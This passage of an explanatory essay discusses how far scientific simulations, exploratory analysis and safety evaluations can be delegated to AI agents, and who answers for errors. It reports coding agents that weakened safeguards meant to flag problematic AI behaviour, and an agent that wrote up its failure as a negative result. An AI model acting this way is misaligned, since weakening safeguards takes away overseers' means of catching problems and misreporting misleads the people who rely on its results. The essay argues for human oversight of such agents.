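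A routine simulation is the easiest of the three to delegate in full. A second simulation takes few resources, so an agent can build one from the original sources and compare the results. A clear specification isn't enough, though, since the detailed one for the wind turbine workshop still had the wrong crane doing the work. The purpose also matters, because the same simulation could support a classroom exercise or the purchase of a new crane. Under the cost rule for checkpoints, only the purchase would justify much of an expert's time.

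In exploratory analysis, agents can search for patterns if people or tests on fresh data determine which ones to accept. Suppose an agent tests 200 patterns, none of them real, and accepts any that would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. About ten will pass. If the agent retests those ten on data it has not used, on average only 0.5 will pass again. Retesting filters out most chance patterns, but if the same miscalibrated instrument produced all the data, the false pattern it creates will appear in both data sets. The second data set therefore needs to come from a different instrument or laboratory, and a person should review the surviving patterns before anyone uses scarce samples to study them.

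A safety evaluation is better delegated in parts. Agents can run established tests, look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and check each other's code. People should still choose what to measure and decide whether to release, even though they will sometimes get these wrong too. Otherwise agents would both set the standard and judge whether they had met it. There is also reason to keep agents away from the safeguards. EconoTimes, citing an OpenAI incident report from October, reports that two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

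An independent reference is the most important of the four properties when the specification may be flawed. A requester can misjudge how clear the question is and, for the same reason, underestimate how serious an error would be. A reference that does not depend on the requester's beliefs can reveal both mistakes.

### Who answers for an error when the agent followed the request?

An AI agent can't repay a wasted budget or lose a professional licence, so people and organisations have to bear the responsibility. How they should share it depends on who could have discovered the flaw in the specification.

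If a requester types 10 litres when the vessel holds 1.0, and nothing in the request reveals the mistake, the requester is responsible, because the agent did what a competent assistant would have done with the same information. If the request contradicts itself, as the gas problem does, the requester still made the mistake, but a developer who sells a system for scientific work should expect such mistakes and give the system a way to report them.

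Some developers deliberately choose otherwise. ChicagoHAI's *NeuriCo*, the public guide to the system behind the 180 runs, advertises that the system "always proceeds" to execution and creates synthetic data or baselines when none exist. A user only has to supply a title, a field and a hypothesis, such as that language models can distinguish causal relationships from correlations. The agent then decides which models and relationships to test and how well the models must do. This is a reasonable design for trying out many ideas with little effort, and users can read about it in advance. But someone who reads only the resulting paper won't know from it what the agent filled in, so whoever publishes the paper should state which choices and data came from the agent.

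Evaluators and managers can also remove the option to stop. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to produce a paper, with no way to abstain, and acknowledge that this may have led one agent to write up its failure as a negative result. A manager who demands a result from every overnight run creates the same pressure and should share responsibility for the silent repairs that follow.

The person who approves the work is responsible for what they could reasonably have seen. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The outlet argues that teams working this way need to make clear who is responsible for reviewing results and approving changes. An engineer who has the test results and time to read them can fairly accept that responsibility. If the system hid a changed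 assumption, or the engineer had 50 such requests to approve in one morning, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the approval process.
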